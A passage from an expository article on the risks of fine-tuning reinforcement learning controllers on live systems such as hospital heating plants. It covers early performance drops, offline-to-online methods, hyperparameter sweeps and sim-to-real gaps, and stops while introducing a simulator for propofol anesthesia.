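# The risk of deploying reinforcement learning while it is still being tuned

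## Why tuning is cheap in a game and costly on a real system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes what follows, receives a score, and adjusts its later choices to raise its total score. Engineers have applied it to video games, robot arms, online advertising and the cooling of large buildings. While learning, the program will try some actions that are worse than what it did before, and how much harm they do depends largely on where it tries them.

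Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The existing controller keeps the wards within a reasonable temperature range but probably uses more energy than necessary. A learning program might reduce that energy use, but patients would be in the hospital while it learned. Wang and colleagues argue that the program must maintain the current level of comfort and improve efficiency slowly.

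### The parts of the problem

Every few minutes, the controller reads the condition of the building, called the state (temperatures, water flow, which machines are running). It then takes an action, such as changing the target temperature of the chilled water. A policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be a page of hand-written logic or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment firm Trane that read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes. The system ran two cooling plants, one at a university and one in a commercial building that contained a clinic.

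After each action comes a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The rewards of one run, say one day in the hospital, add up to the return. Later rewards sometimes count for less, in which case the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The record of the run, with its states, actions and rewards, is a trajectory. A single return is weak evidence about a policy, since a mild day makes almost any controller look good. What matters is the policy's performance, the average return it would earn over a great many runs. In symbols, J(π) = E[G | π], where π stands for the policy and E for the average over everything that chance decides, such as the weather.

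People write the reward, and a policy's performance on it means little if they write it badly. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. Their reward subtracted the energy used and a weight times the number of degrees by which the room was outside its comfort range. At the smallest weights they tried, the policy with the best score left the heating off. Luo and colleagues instead counted only energy in the reward, and handled comfort and equipment protection with 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 limits on the measurements. The hospital also needs either a penalty in the reward or a limit outside it to discourage or rule out policies that leave a ward cold.

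### Two meanings of tuning

Engineers use the word "tuning" for both the learning itself, in which the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy based on rewards, and the work people do to adjust the algorithm. Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose because the algorithm does not learn them. Examples include the learning rate (how far a single update moves the policy) and the amount of random variation in the policy's actions. Often only a full run of learning shows whether a setting was good, so a search over a hundred settings may take a hundred runs.

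Offline training uses only stored records, such as a year of the hospital's temperature and energy logs, and does not act on the building. The policy that produced those records is called the behaviour policy. In online learning, the policy learns while it acts on the system. Many projects train a policy offline first and then let it keep learning in use, which is called online fine-tuning.

In simulation, tuning of either sort takes little time. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each controller on 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of running the house. With 128 simulated copies running in parallel, this took about 10 to 13 minutes on one graphics processor. To choose each version's hyperparameters, they ran 128 trials with three learners each and stopped the weaker trials early. Even if every trial had stopped at its first checkpoint, a single search would have used more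 than 1,000 years of simulated heating. Wang and colleagues remark that to do the same on the real system, engineers would have to run their search with patients and doctors in the building.

### What a simulated game allows

The classic demonstration of large-scale learning is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI built to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI (2019) reported that the system had played about 45,000 years of the game over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reconciles these figures by explaining that training itself took 180 days, but restarts and returns to earlier versions stretched it over the ten months.

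A game can absorb this much trial and error because it resets after every match, so a disastrous one has no effect on the next. It can also run in as many copies as the computers will hold. Each Dota game ran at about half normal speed so that the machines could hold slightly more than twice as many at once, and learning was fast because so many games ran in parallel. The simulated house gained from both speed and number, with 128 copies that each went through about 98 days of heating in roughly ten minutes.

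Above all, failure in the game hurt nobody. The policy played 80% of its games against itself and the rest against its own older versions, so the loser was always a version of the same program. Berner and colleagues also changed the model or its surroundings more than twenty times during training, and many further attempts failed. They write that retraining from scratch after every change would have taken a prohibitive amount of time and money. The project was still expensive, but the expense was for computing, and the developer paid it. OpenAI noted that gathering that much experience can be "impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

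### What is missing on a real system

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) observes that real systems have no separate training environment and often exist in a single copy, as the hospital's heating plant does. The policy therefore tries every action on the system that people are using.

A real system also runs in real time. Each of Luo and colleagues' cooling plants produced around 300 data points a day, so 1.2 million steps would take about eleven years. The building managers expected the new controller to match the old one within a few weeks, or several thousand data points. The three-month trials were too short to compare versions of the algorithm, because each version would have had to run through a fair range of weather. Luo and colleagues therefore could not say how much any design choice had contributed to the savings, which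 were 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

A building does not reset the way a game does. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the old controller and the new one, and had to discard the first two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller's effects lingered. The plant also keeps changing over months as heat exchangers clog and are cleaned, and sensors drift and are recalibrated, so a policy that suited it in March may suit it less well in September.

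In some real systems, such as the online advertising and drug therapy that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention, the result of a decision may take months to appear. A hospital can see its energy use within the hour, but if the new policy wears out a compressor by switching it too often, the wear may not show until much later, after the policy has made the same mistake thousands of times. The damage to the machine or to a patient may also be permanent.

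Finally, people already depend on the existing policy in a real system. The hospital has a controller that works tolerably, and the learner's first attempts could perform worse, whereas a program starting to learn Dota replaces nothing. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that owners usually require some minimum performance before they deploy a learning system.

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let a learning controller set the thermostat in an occupied Indiana house for a month in winter. As a precaution, they started the policy as an imitation of the existing control, learned from records, and used a fixed rule to keep the thermostat from going below 17 °C. The house still grew quite cold on the first day, and the occupants complained on the second. The program then gave more weight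 to comfort. Two more complaints came about three weeks into the trial, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature set in the occupants' own schedule.

Over the month the controller used 20.9% less energy than constant-setpoint operation, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder, at 18.3 °C on average instead of 19.9 °C. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8%. By a standard formula, about 14% of people would have been dissatisfied with the temperature, compared with 7% under the old control. Practitioners usually accept 10%. The test covered only one house, and the figures for the old control come from an earlier winter. Whether the new policy was better depends on how much a degree of warmth is worth to the people in the house, and the engineers had set that value by hand.

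### Why a simulator does not settle the matter

The natural alternative is to do all the tuning in a simulator and install the finished policy, which sometimes works. OpenAI trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, then ran it on a physical hand. Mulayim and colleagues list an earlier 30-day trial in a Swiss test residence, where a policy from a simulator saved 26 to 32% of the energy with no loss of comfort.

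An agent trained in a simulator can also fail almost completely on the real system. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a physical test platform on which such an agent scored below 0.03, on a scale where human performance is 1. An agent trained on the real system scored about 0.49. One reason, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), is that no simulator is perfect, and a policy can earn a high score in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. In many cases there is no good simulator at all. Luo and colleagues had none accurate enough for their plants, and Mulayim and colleagues point out that building one for every house would bring back the engineering work that reinforcement learning was supposed to save.

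A simulator can rule out many poor policies before they reach the hospital, but the policy that is deployed may still be no better than the controller already in use.

### What counts as a bad policy

The initial policy, π₀, is the policy in use before tuning begins; many papers call it the baseline policy. A candidate policy is a new one that the learning algorithm has proposed and nobody has yet released. A policy π is bad if its performance is below that of the initial policy:

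J(π) < J(π₀).

Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, considers the treatment of a disease that is sometimes fatal. Doctors already follow some policy when they treat patients, and a new policy is fit for use only if it is, with high confidence, at least as good. A worse policy is bad even if further learning would later make it better than the initial one, because that improvement is a forecast and patients are treated under the policy as it is today. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15*, sets the same minimum as the aim for a learning algorithm, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a different minimum where the current policy's performance is not the right one.

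The measured fall in performance depends on the choice of π₀. Wang and colleagues measure the fall during fine-tuning from the offline-trained policy, but the hospital is concerned with the fall from its previous controller. Suppose the old controller scores 100 and the offline-trained policy 90, which makes the offline-trained policy a bad one by the definition above. If the score never drops below 90 during fine-tuning, the measured fall is zero, even though the wards have been worse off since the old controller was replaced.

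### How long a loss takes to repay

Suppose the initial policy scores 100 points a day for comfort and energy combined. The hospital lets a new policy learn on the live system. The new policy scores 60 points a day for the first 30 days and 110 a day after that, which is 10% better than the initial policy.

The hospital loses 40 × 30 = 1,200 points in the first 30 days. The better policy then gains 10 points a day, so recovering the loss takes 1,200 / 10 = 120 days, until day 150. In general, if the policy loses d points a day for L days and then gains g points a day, recovering the loss takes another d × L / g days.

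| Daily loss while learning | Days of loss | Daily gain afterwards | Days to repay | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 | day 150 |
| 40 | 30 | 5 | 240 | day 270 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | day 50 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | day 60 |

Real learning curves tend to rise gradually, but this changes the total less than one might expect. Suppose the score drops at once from the initial policy's 100 to 60, then climbs by one point a day until it reaches 110. By day 40, when the score is back to 100, the hospital has lost 800 points. It regains 50 points by day 50 and needs another 75 days to regain the remaining 750, so it does not recover the full loss until day 125.

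These figures are optimistic because they are based on a certain gain of 10%. Nobody knows the gain in advance, and if it is half that size, the wait doubles. The figures also depend on the plant staying the same. Five months is about the length of a heating season, and a new boiler or a change in the use of a wing may come before the gains make up for the earlier losses. The wait is even longer if later rewards count for less. The gains can also be small compared with the project's other costs. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time, at over $1,000, is worth several years of energy savings in a typical home.

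Still, the trade is often reasonable. If the owner of an empty warehouse wastes some energy for a month to save more over several years, that is an ordinary investment. The loss and the gain are both financial, both fall to the owner, and nothing irreversible has happened.

In the hospital, the early losses and later gains fall on different people. A patient whose condition worsens in a cold ward in the first week gets nothing from a lower energy bill in the spring, and combining the two in one score hides this. An average over the whole building can also hide harm, since one ward may be much worse off while the others improve slightly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore advise looking at the worst-off user. Where the early loss may be an injury or a death, no later gain makes up for it, and the only acceptable course is to keep the bad policy from being released.

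Researchers also use the word "safe" in other senses. Thomas lists several, including guarantees that a system will never enter certain states, limits on which policies an algorithm may consider, and the problem of badly specified goals. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues treat safety as a set of constraints, so the algorithm maximises reward while keeping each kind of harm under a fixed limit. For releasing a new policy, "safe" has a narrower meaning: the new policy is no worse than the initial one. A system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. In the Indiana house, the system obeyed the rule against settings below 17 °C throughout, but the occupants were still uncomfortable on the second day. A policy might also beat the hospital's old controller on average but let an operating theatre grow too warm once a month.

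## Why early policies can do worse than the initial policy

Suppose the hospital trains a policy on a year of its own logs, and the policy runs the heating about as well as the old controller. The engineers then turn on online fine-tuning. In many experiments of this kind, performance falls soon after learning starts and only later rises above its starting level. Papers also call this early drop unlearning or a dip. Most explanations start with the numbers the learner uses to compare actions.

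### How a learner compares actions

Most of the algorithms in these experiments estimate how good each action is. The estimate, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The critic is the network that produces these estimates, and the actor is the network that chooses actions. During training, the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates, so errors in the estimates soon lead the policy to choose worse actions.

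The algorithm could wait for the end of each run and use the actual return, but that is slow and noisy. It usually updates after every step instead. If action a earned reward r and led to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would choose next. This use of one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It lets the algorithm learn from every five-minute reading, but it also carries a mistake about one state back to the states that lead to it.

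Offline training leaves some of these mistakes uncorrected. If the logs contain no hot afternoon with both chillers off, the network's estimate for that situation is extrapolated from other situations, and further training on the same logs will not test it.

### One exploratory step into an unseen state

Wang and colleagues use a two-state example to show how such an estimate can make an already optimal policy worse. In the first state, s₀, the policy takes the best action, a₀. The other action, a₁, leads to a second state, s₁, which never occurs in the records. By chance, the estimate for an action in s₁ is far too high.

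In a made-up example, a₀ gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while a₁ gives no reward and leads to s₁, where the next action gives a reward of 2 and ends the run. The estimates start at 10 for a₀, 4 for a₁ and 20 for the action in s₁. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and γ is 1.

| Run | Action in s₀ | Return | Estimate for a₁ after the run | Estimate for the action in s₁ after the run |
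|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁, to explore | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | a₁ | 2 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | a₁ | 2 | 9 | 4.25 |
| 4 | a₀ | 10 | 9 | 4.25 |

The exploratory run loses 8 points, as any trial of a bad action would. But it also raises the estimate for a₁ from 4 to 12, above the 10 for a₀, so the policy chooses a₁ as the action with the highest estimate in the next two runs and loses another 16 points. Only repeated visits to s₁ bring the estimates down. A real controller has many states like s₁, and each may need its own visits.

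Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in simulated control tasks. They trained the initial policy with InAC, an offline algorithm that avoids actions missing from the records. They then fine-tuned it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm that keeps some randomness in the policy. After 10,000 steps of SAC, performance had generally fallen, and the policy had shifted towards actions that the original critic rated highly but the initial policy had avoided. Wang and colleagues interpret these as actions missing from the records whose estimates were high by accident. When they fine-tuned with InAC instead, the policy mostly did not shift this way.

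### Familiar actions rated too low

Overestimation was a known hazard well before 2023, and many offline algorithms countered it by keeping estimates deliberately low. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the training error:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions),

where α sets the strength. To reduce the penalty, the algorithm lowers its estimates for actions that the policy favours but the records lack.

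*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) traced an early drop in performance to this precaution, finding that CQL's estimates can end up far below the return of any real policy. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 but has an estimate of 3. During fine-tuning, the policy tries a new action worth 5, and real rewards pull its estimate up towards 5. Once that estimate passes 3, the policy switches to the new action and loses half its return.

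In a simulated task where a robot picks up an object and puts it down elsewhere, the average estimate jumped when fine-tuning began. Performance recovered while the estimates rose to the true scale. This timing fits the explanation but does not rule out other causes.

The remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), stops pushing an estimate down once it reaches the value of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy is worth 7 in the example, the familiar action keeps an estimate of about 7, and the new action worth 5 cannot replace it. An action worth 8 still could, so performance might fall from 10 to 8. This would help the hospital by keeping performance from falling below that of the old controller, which is its behaviour policy. Nakamoto and colleagues note, however, that this limit is not guaranteed in every state when a neural network makes the estimates.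 Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of their 11 tasks and became a common starting point for later work, but that work also found early drops that Cal-QL did not prevent.

### When the data change

Nakamoto and colleagues kept using the old records during fine-tuning, mixed with new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested what happens without them. In one of their tasks, taken from D4RL, a public collection of simulated tasks with stored records, a robot arm does several jobs in a kitchen. They trained policies with CQL and with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another cautious offline algorithm. When fine-tuning used only new data, the success rates of these policies fell to nearly 0% at once and never recovered. A Cal-QL policy also fell, then recovered, but had difficulty improving on its starting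 level. All three algorithms worked as intended when fine-tuning also used the old records.

The estimates stayed accurate on the new data but became badly wrong on the old data. The error grew as Zhou and colleagues cut the share of old records in each batch from 25% to 10%, 5% and zero. A policy in use encounters different situations from those in the logs, and a network trained only on the new situations becomes less accurate on the logged ones.

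Zhou and colleagues also found that the value estimates fell at the start of fine-tuning. The first live steps reach combinations of state and action that the records lack, where cautious training has set the estimates very low. Bootstrapping then passes those low values back to the actions that led there. In the two-state example, bootstrapping spread a value that was too high. Zhou and colleagues call the fall a "downward spiral", and by the time the estimates recovered, the policy had lost what it learned offline.

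Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish "unlearning", a drop from which the learner may recover, from "forgetting", damage that makes recovery by further learning nearly impossible. The two may look the same in the first days, but the difference matters to the hospital. It could weigh a temporary loss against later gains, whereas after forgetting it would have to put the old policy back.

Their own method lets the initial policy act unchanged for a 5,000-step warm-up before any learning, so that the first updates use data from a policy that works. Performance still fell at first, but it recovered quickly. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, also fine-tuned without old records, on simulated kitchen, maze and robot-hand tasks. They found, however, that no length of warm-up reliably prevented an early collapse, and neither did changing the learning rate, the network size, the number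 of updates per step or the strength of Cal-QL's penalty.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the policy recovered and how well it did later, while Cho and colleagues measured its lowest performance in the first 100,000 steps. In a hospital, the policy may harm a patient when its performance is lowest, even if it later recovers.

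Cho and colleagues also tried penalising any movement of the estimates away from their pretrained values. The estimates changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. Bad estimates may contribute to the drop in these tasks, but controlling them was not enough to prevent it. Cho and colleagues concluded that the policy itself needs to be held steady.

The critic's estimates have to change somewhat during fine-tuning anyway. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic trained on the records with an untrained one, starting from the same policy on six simulated robot tasks. The trained critic gave little or no lasting advantage, and on several tasks it slowed learning. It had learned to estimate the returns of the initial policy, but fine-tuning needs estimates for the better policy it is meant to produce.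 Even when the initial policy succeeded almost every time, the two critics ranked some actions differently.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that starting with an untrained critic often disrupts the policy in the early stages. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the same warning. The methods in both papers train the new critic for a while before the policy relies on it.

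### Overwritten behaviour

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that improves its action in one state may worsen its action in another. For example, a heating policy that learns during January may get worse at choosing actions for July, and the January data would not show this.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) illustrates this drop in performance with a simple two-state example. The policy has already learned to act well in the second state, but fine-tuning starts it in the first. The same parameter controls its behaviour in both states, so adjusting that parameter for the first state destroys the behaviour learned for the second. In another version, the policy starts as an almost perfect copy of a good one, but the small error is enough for fine-tuning to move it towards a worse solution.

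Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that a common safeguard can itself overwrite the initial policy. Many offline algorithms include behavioural cloning, which trains a network to imitate the recorded actions and so keeps the policy close to behaviour already tried. If the cloning continues after the recorded data is gone, the network imitates the learner's own recent actions, which cover few situations and are often poor. The policy's range of actions narrows, so the critic receives less varied data and becomes worse at distinguishing good situations from bad.

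One alternative to continued cloning is to freeze the network that imitates the records. In the simplest version, the frozen network proposes several actions, and a critic that continues to learn picks one. Islam and colleagues compared freezing with continued cloning on 35 simulated tasks, with three runs of each. After a million live steps on a task with two cubes, the success rate was 85% with immediate freezing and 40% with continued cloning. On a task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball, the rates were 71% and 19%. Making the cloning ten times weaker or ten times stronger did not prevent the collapse in performance.

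The damage began early, with the layer nearest the output drifting within 1,000 to 10,000 steps and the deeper layers moving more slowly. Stopping the cloning after 500,000 steps still gave 53% and 50% on the two tasks, so part of the original behaviour had survived until then.

Freezing helped only with networks that can represent several different good actions for the same state. With simpler networks, which spread their choices around a single action, performance collapsed whether or not the cloning continued. The evidence is also limited to three runs per task. Still, the result suggests that a project that must delete its records, perhaps because they contain patient data, may then need to turn off a rule that kept the policy stable in offline training.

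Training a policy for longer on recorded data (offline) does not protect it. In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), continuing offline training after scores had levelled off left fewer of the network's units active. Policies trained offline for one or two million steps then improved little online.

### The cost of exploration itself

Even a learner with good estimates has to try some actions whose results it does not know. Wang and colleagues point out that an unusual action is riskier near the start of a run, because it may lead to states that the offline-trained policy handles badly, and the poor performance can then last for the rest of the run. The same action near the end can do little harm. A game or a robot task ends after a set number of steps, but a heating plant keeps running, so there are few moments when an unusual action carries so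 little risk.

Very poor policies can also lie between a good policy and a better one. Wang and colleagues blended a nearly optimal initial policy with the policy that SAC eventually reached, in different proportions. A 70:30 blend performed about as well as a random policy, and blends were nearly optimal again only when the final policy made up more than about 80% of the mix. Learning need not follow this straight line between the two policies, so the test does not prove that a drop is inevitable, but it does show that small steps alone may not prevent one.

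### How far performance falls

To measure the drop, Wang and colleagues use

(lowest performance during fine-tuning − initial performance) / initial performance.

If the initial policy scores 90 and the lowest score during fine-tuning is 27, the relative change is (27 − 90) / 90 = −0.7, a fall of 70%.

The measure uses only the lowest return, so a brief drop counts as much as a long one of the same depth. Random variation can also register as a drop. Suppose a policy never changes, and its return averages 90 but varies between 80 and 100 from run to run. The formula then gives a fall of 11%, from 90 to 80, although the policy did not get worse. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a policy got worse, but many of the drops in the experiments are too large to be this kind of noise.

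In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues began with nearly optimal policies that they had trained on expert records from D4RL. They ran each algorithm 15 times on two simulated tasks. Besides plain SAC they chose three methods that should offer some protection:

- Policy Expansion (PEX) keeps a fixed copy of the offline policy and chooses between its actions and those of a second policy that learns.
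- PROTO penalises the policy for changing too much.
- The third method trains ten critics with CQL and then switches to SAC.

Every one of them suffered a drop on at least one of the two tasks, and none fully prevented severe degradation.

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the quality of the initial policy by training with InAC on records of three qualities. They then fine-tuned the policies with SAC, again with 15 runs. Each task was to make a simulated body move forward: HalfCheetah, with two legs and a long trunk; Hopper, with a single leg; or Walker2d, a two-legged walker. In HalfCheetah, the better policies had large drops in performance. In Hopper and Walker2d, every policy fell to a near-random level before recovering.

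Wang and colleagues conclude that better initial policies tend to fall further. This is partly arithmetic, because if every policy falls to the same level, the one that started highest falls furthest. Whatever the cause, a hospital whose controller already works well has more to lose from an early drop than one whose controller is poor, and less to gain afterwards.

### Avoiding the drop slows the learning

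Continuing to use a cautious offline algorithm during fine-tuning can limit the drop. Wang and colleagues tried this with InAC, IQL and AWAC. All three largely prevented the drop, though IQL less well, but they learned slowly. SAC's performance fell much further, yet it finished well ahead of them in a couple of the settings.

More cautious value estimates did not prevent the early drop in performance. When Wang and colleagues used the lowest estimate from ten critics, performance in HalfCheetah and Walker2d fell quickly and had not returned to its initial level after 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance also fell severely, but the policy then learned faster and ended up performing better. They propose Automatic Jump-Start, which gives the learning policy control of more of each run as its estimated performance improves.

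*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off across 63 settings, which combined 21 sets of records with three ways of training a policy from them. The paper sorted the settings by comparing the offline-trained policy's return with the average return in its records. The policy's return is higher in the "superior" regime, about equal in the "comparable" regime, and lower in the "inferior" regime.

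The table gives their averages for the superior regime over 500,000 steps, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance or certain success. Both columns are measured from the initial policy.

| Method of fine-tuning | Lowest point | Best point |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | −0.40 | +0.43 |
| Warm-up of 5,000 steps, then new data only | −0.39 | +0.47 |
| Old records mixed in | −0.38 | +0.42 |
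| Offline algorithm's restraint kept | −0.20 | +0.32 |
| Restraint kept and old records mixed in | −0.12 | +0.27 |

The most cautious method cut the average fall by about two thirds but also reduced the gain by more than a third. The warm-up made almost no difference to the lowest point, which agrees with the findings of Cho and colleagues. The spread between settings was often as large as the average, so these figures are a poor forecast for any single project.

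According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning should protect whichever is better, the policy or the old records. If the policy is better (the superior regime), that means staying close to it. If the records are better (the inferior regime), it means continuing to learn from them. The approach they predicted would do better did so in 45 of the 63 settings, and the opposite approach did better in only 3. In the other 15, either the two approaches tied when they expected a winner, or one won when they expected a tie.

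The inferior regime is the worrying one for the hospital, because there the offline-trained policy is already worse than the controller that produced the logs. In one task, where a simulated robot hand opens a door, every logged attempt succeeded, but the policy that Cal-QL trained on them succeeded only 11% of the time. Li and colleagues measure loss against the better of the policy and the logged performance, so they include this loss from offline training, which Wang and colleagues' formula leaves out. In this regime, fine-tuning on new data alone on average never got back to the logged performance in 500,000 steps, and its best result was still 0.22 below.

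A team must know how well the offline-trained policy performs to tell which regime its project is in. Li and colleagues could measure this by running the policy in the simulator. The hospital would have to either let the policy control the wards or estimate its performance from the logs.

### How long recovery takes

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on recovery, meaning a return to the performance level before fine-tuning. It introduces HiP3, a system that trains a pool of policies offline and chooses among them while fine-tuning them online. The tests covered eight settings, with three runs each, using HalfCheetah and Hopper both as they were in the recorded data and with changes such as stronger gravity and more friction.

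The median recovery time was 12,000 steps. Of the 24 runs, 18 recovered within 20,000 steps and all of them within 38,000. Median recovery times were 7,000 to 11,000 steps on HalfCheetah and 17,000 to 26,000 on Hopper. The runs' lowest scores averaged between 11 and 47, depending on the setting, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. HiP3 had the best average results after fine-tuning, but on the unchanged tasks its early drop was on average more than twice as deep as Cal-QL's.

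The time a real machine needs for 12,000 steps depends on how often the controller acts. Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm that fits a block into a frame, and their 5,000 warm-up steps took 11 minutes. The table converts HiP3's step counts into time at that pace and at the pace of two building controllers.

| System | Time per step | 12,000 steps | 38,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
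| Robot arm | about 0.13 seconds | 26 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Cooling plant | 5 minutes | 42 days | 132 days |
| House heating | 15 minutes | 125 days | 396 days |

This takes part of a morning for the arm, but a median of six weeks for the cooling plant and more than four months in the slowest case. The plants' managers had expected it to take a few weeks. At the end of that time, the plant would still have to make up the accumulated loss.

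The table converts units and is not a forecast. A step in these simulations covers a small fraction of a second of movement, and nobody knows whether a building would need as many decisions to recover, or far more. HiP3's policies also came from weak records, some from random behaviour and the rest from the early part of another learner's training. Their starting performance was therefore often easy to regain, and a good controller's would be harder. The counts also leave out the live trials that HiP3 uses to pick its candidates, which take up to 500 steps for each policy in the pool.

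All these measurements of the drop come from simulators. The robot-arm results cover only the start and end of fine-tuning, with 13 successes in 20 attempts before it and 20 in 20 after 18 minutes, so the arm's performance in between is unknown. The HiP3 paper advises anyone deploying such a system to consider keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates early on.

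## Choosing hyperparameters before the real system is touched

Keeping some of an offline algorithm's caution during fine-tuning makes the early drop in performance smaller, but engineers have to decide how much to keep. They usually make such choices with a hyperparameter sweep. They list a few values for each hyperparameter, run the learning algorithm with every combination, and keep the combination that scores best. On the hospital's heating plant, each combination would have to control the heating in the wards for a period.

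### What a sweep costs

Suppose an algorithm has four hyperparameters and the engineers try three values of each, which gives 81 combinations. Learning also depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, so if each combination is run only once, the one that does best may just have been lucky. Running each combination five times takes 405 full runs. If a run takes 30 days on the hospital's plant, that is 33 years, and trying three values of a fifth hyperparameter would raise it to about 100 years.

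The patients would suffer from poor policies as well as the delay. Engineers run a sweep because they do not know which settings are bad, so many of the 405 runs will produce policies that treat patients poorly.

Offline training solves part of this problem, because the engineers can train all 405 policies from the logs. But they still have to find out which policy is best, and the obvious way is to let each one run the building for a while.

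### Scores that depend on trial runs

Researchers seldom face this difficulty, because their "real" environment is a simulator. They train many policies from stored records, try each one in the simulator, and report the best score. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such trial runs undermine the main aim of learning offline. According to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), most papers on offline learning continued to report results for the best settings. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, complain that existing methods still rely on undocumented trial runs.

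Getting a score this way requires access that the hospital does not have. The score can also be too high. Suppose all 81 combinations give policies with a true performance of 90, and each trial score varies around 90 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 81 scores will typically be about 102.

The number of trial runs can change which algorithm looks best. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who showed how each algorithm's performance changed with the number of trials. They concluded that behavioural cloning, which only imitates the recorded actions, beat all the methods they compared it with. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) studied variants of PPO, a widely used online algorithm, and suggest that several apparent improvements may come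 from heavier reliance on tuning. A variant that looks better in a paper could therefore do worse in a hospital that cannot tune it.

### How much the settings matter

In the largest recent measurement, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 sets of records from simulated robots, mazes and Atari video games. They tried up to about 200 hyperparameter combinations for each pairing of algorithm and set of records.

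They compared the spread of scores across combinations with the spread across repeats of one combination. The hyperparameters made more difference than chance in 92% of 731 pairings, or 83% once they removed outlying combinations. Among the best quarter of combinations, the two spreads were about equal, so for a team with few trials, avoiding the poor combinations matters more than finding the best one.

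Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the average return in the records, so the hospital's old controller would score 1. On 25 test tasks, six algorithms averaged 0.47 with the default settings of a standard software library. The best quarter of the combinations of settings from a full sweep averaged 0.93. A team that trained on its logs with the default settings could therefore end up with a policy far worse than the controller it wanted to improve.

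On the robot and maze tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 hyperparameter combinations, so a smaller sweep captures much of the benefit. But Omi and colleagues scored every policy over 100 runs. If each run took a day in a hospital, scoring 25 policies that way would take almost seven years.

They also tried borrowing settings from other tasks. For each algorithm, they took the best tenth of its trials on those tasks and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. These defaults scored 0.70 on the test tasks, giving about half the benefit of a full sweep without any trials on the new task. One to three hyperparameters usually accounted for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but these often differed between tasks. To borrow settings this way, the hospital would also need a collection of similar buildings on which somebody had already tuned the algorithm.

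### A hand-built simulator

When experts understand a system well, engineers can write a simulator by hand and train the program in it. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, did this for propofol, an intravenous drug that makes patients unconscious. A patient given too little may become aware during surgery, and too much can depress breathing and circulation. Moore and colleagues expected an untrained program to make "arbitrarily poor" dosing decisions, so they built a simulated patient for it to learn on.

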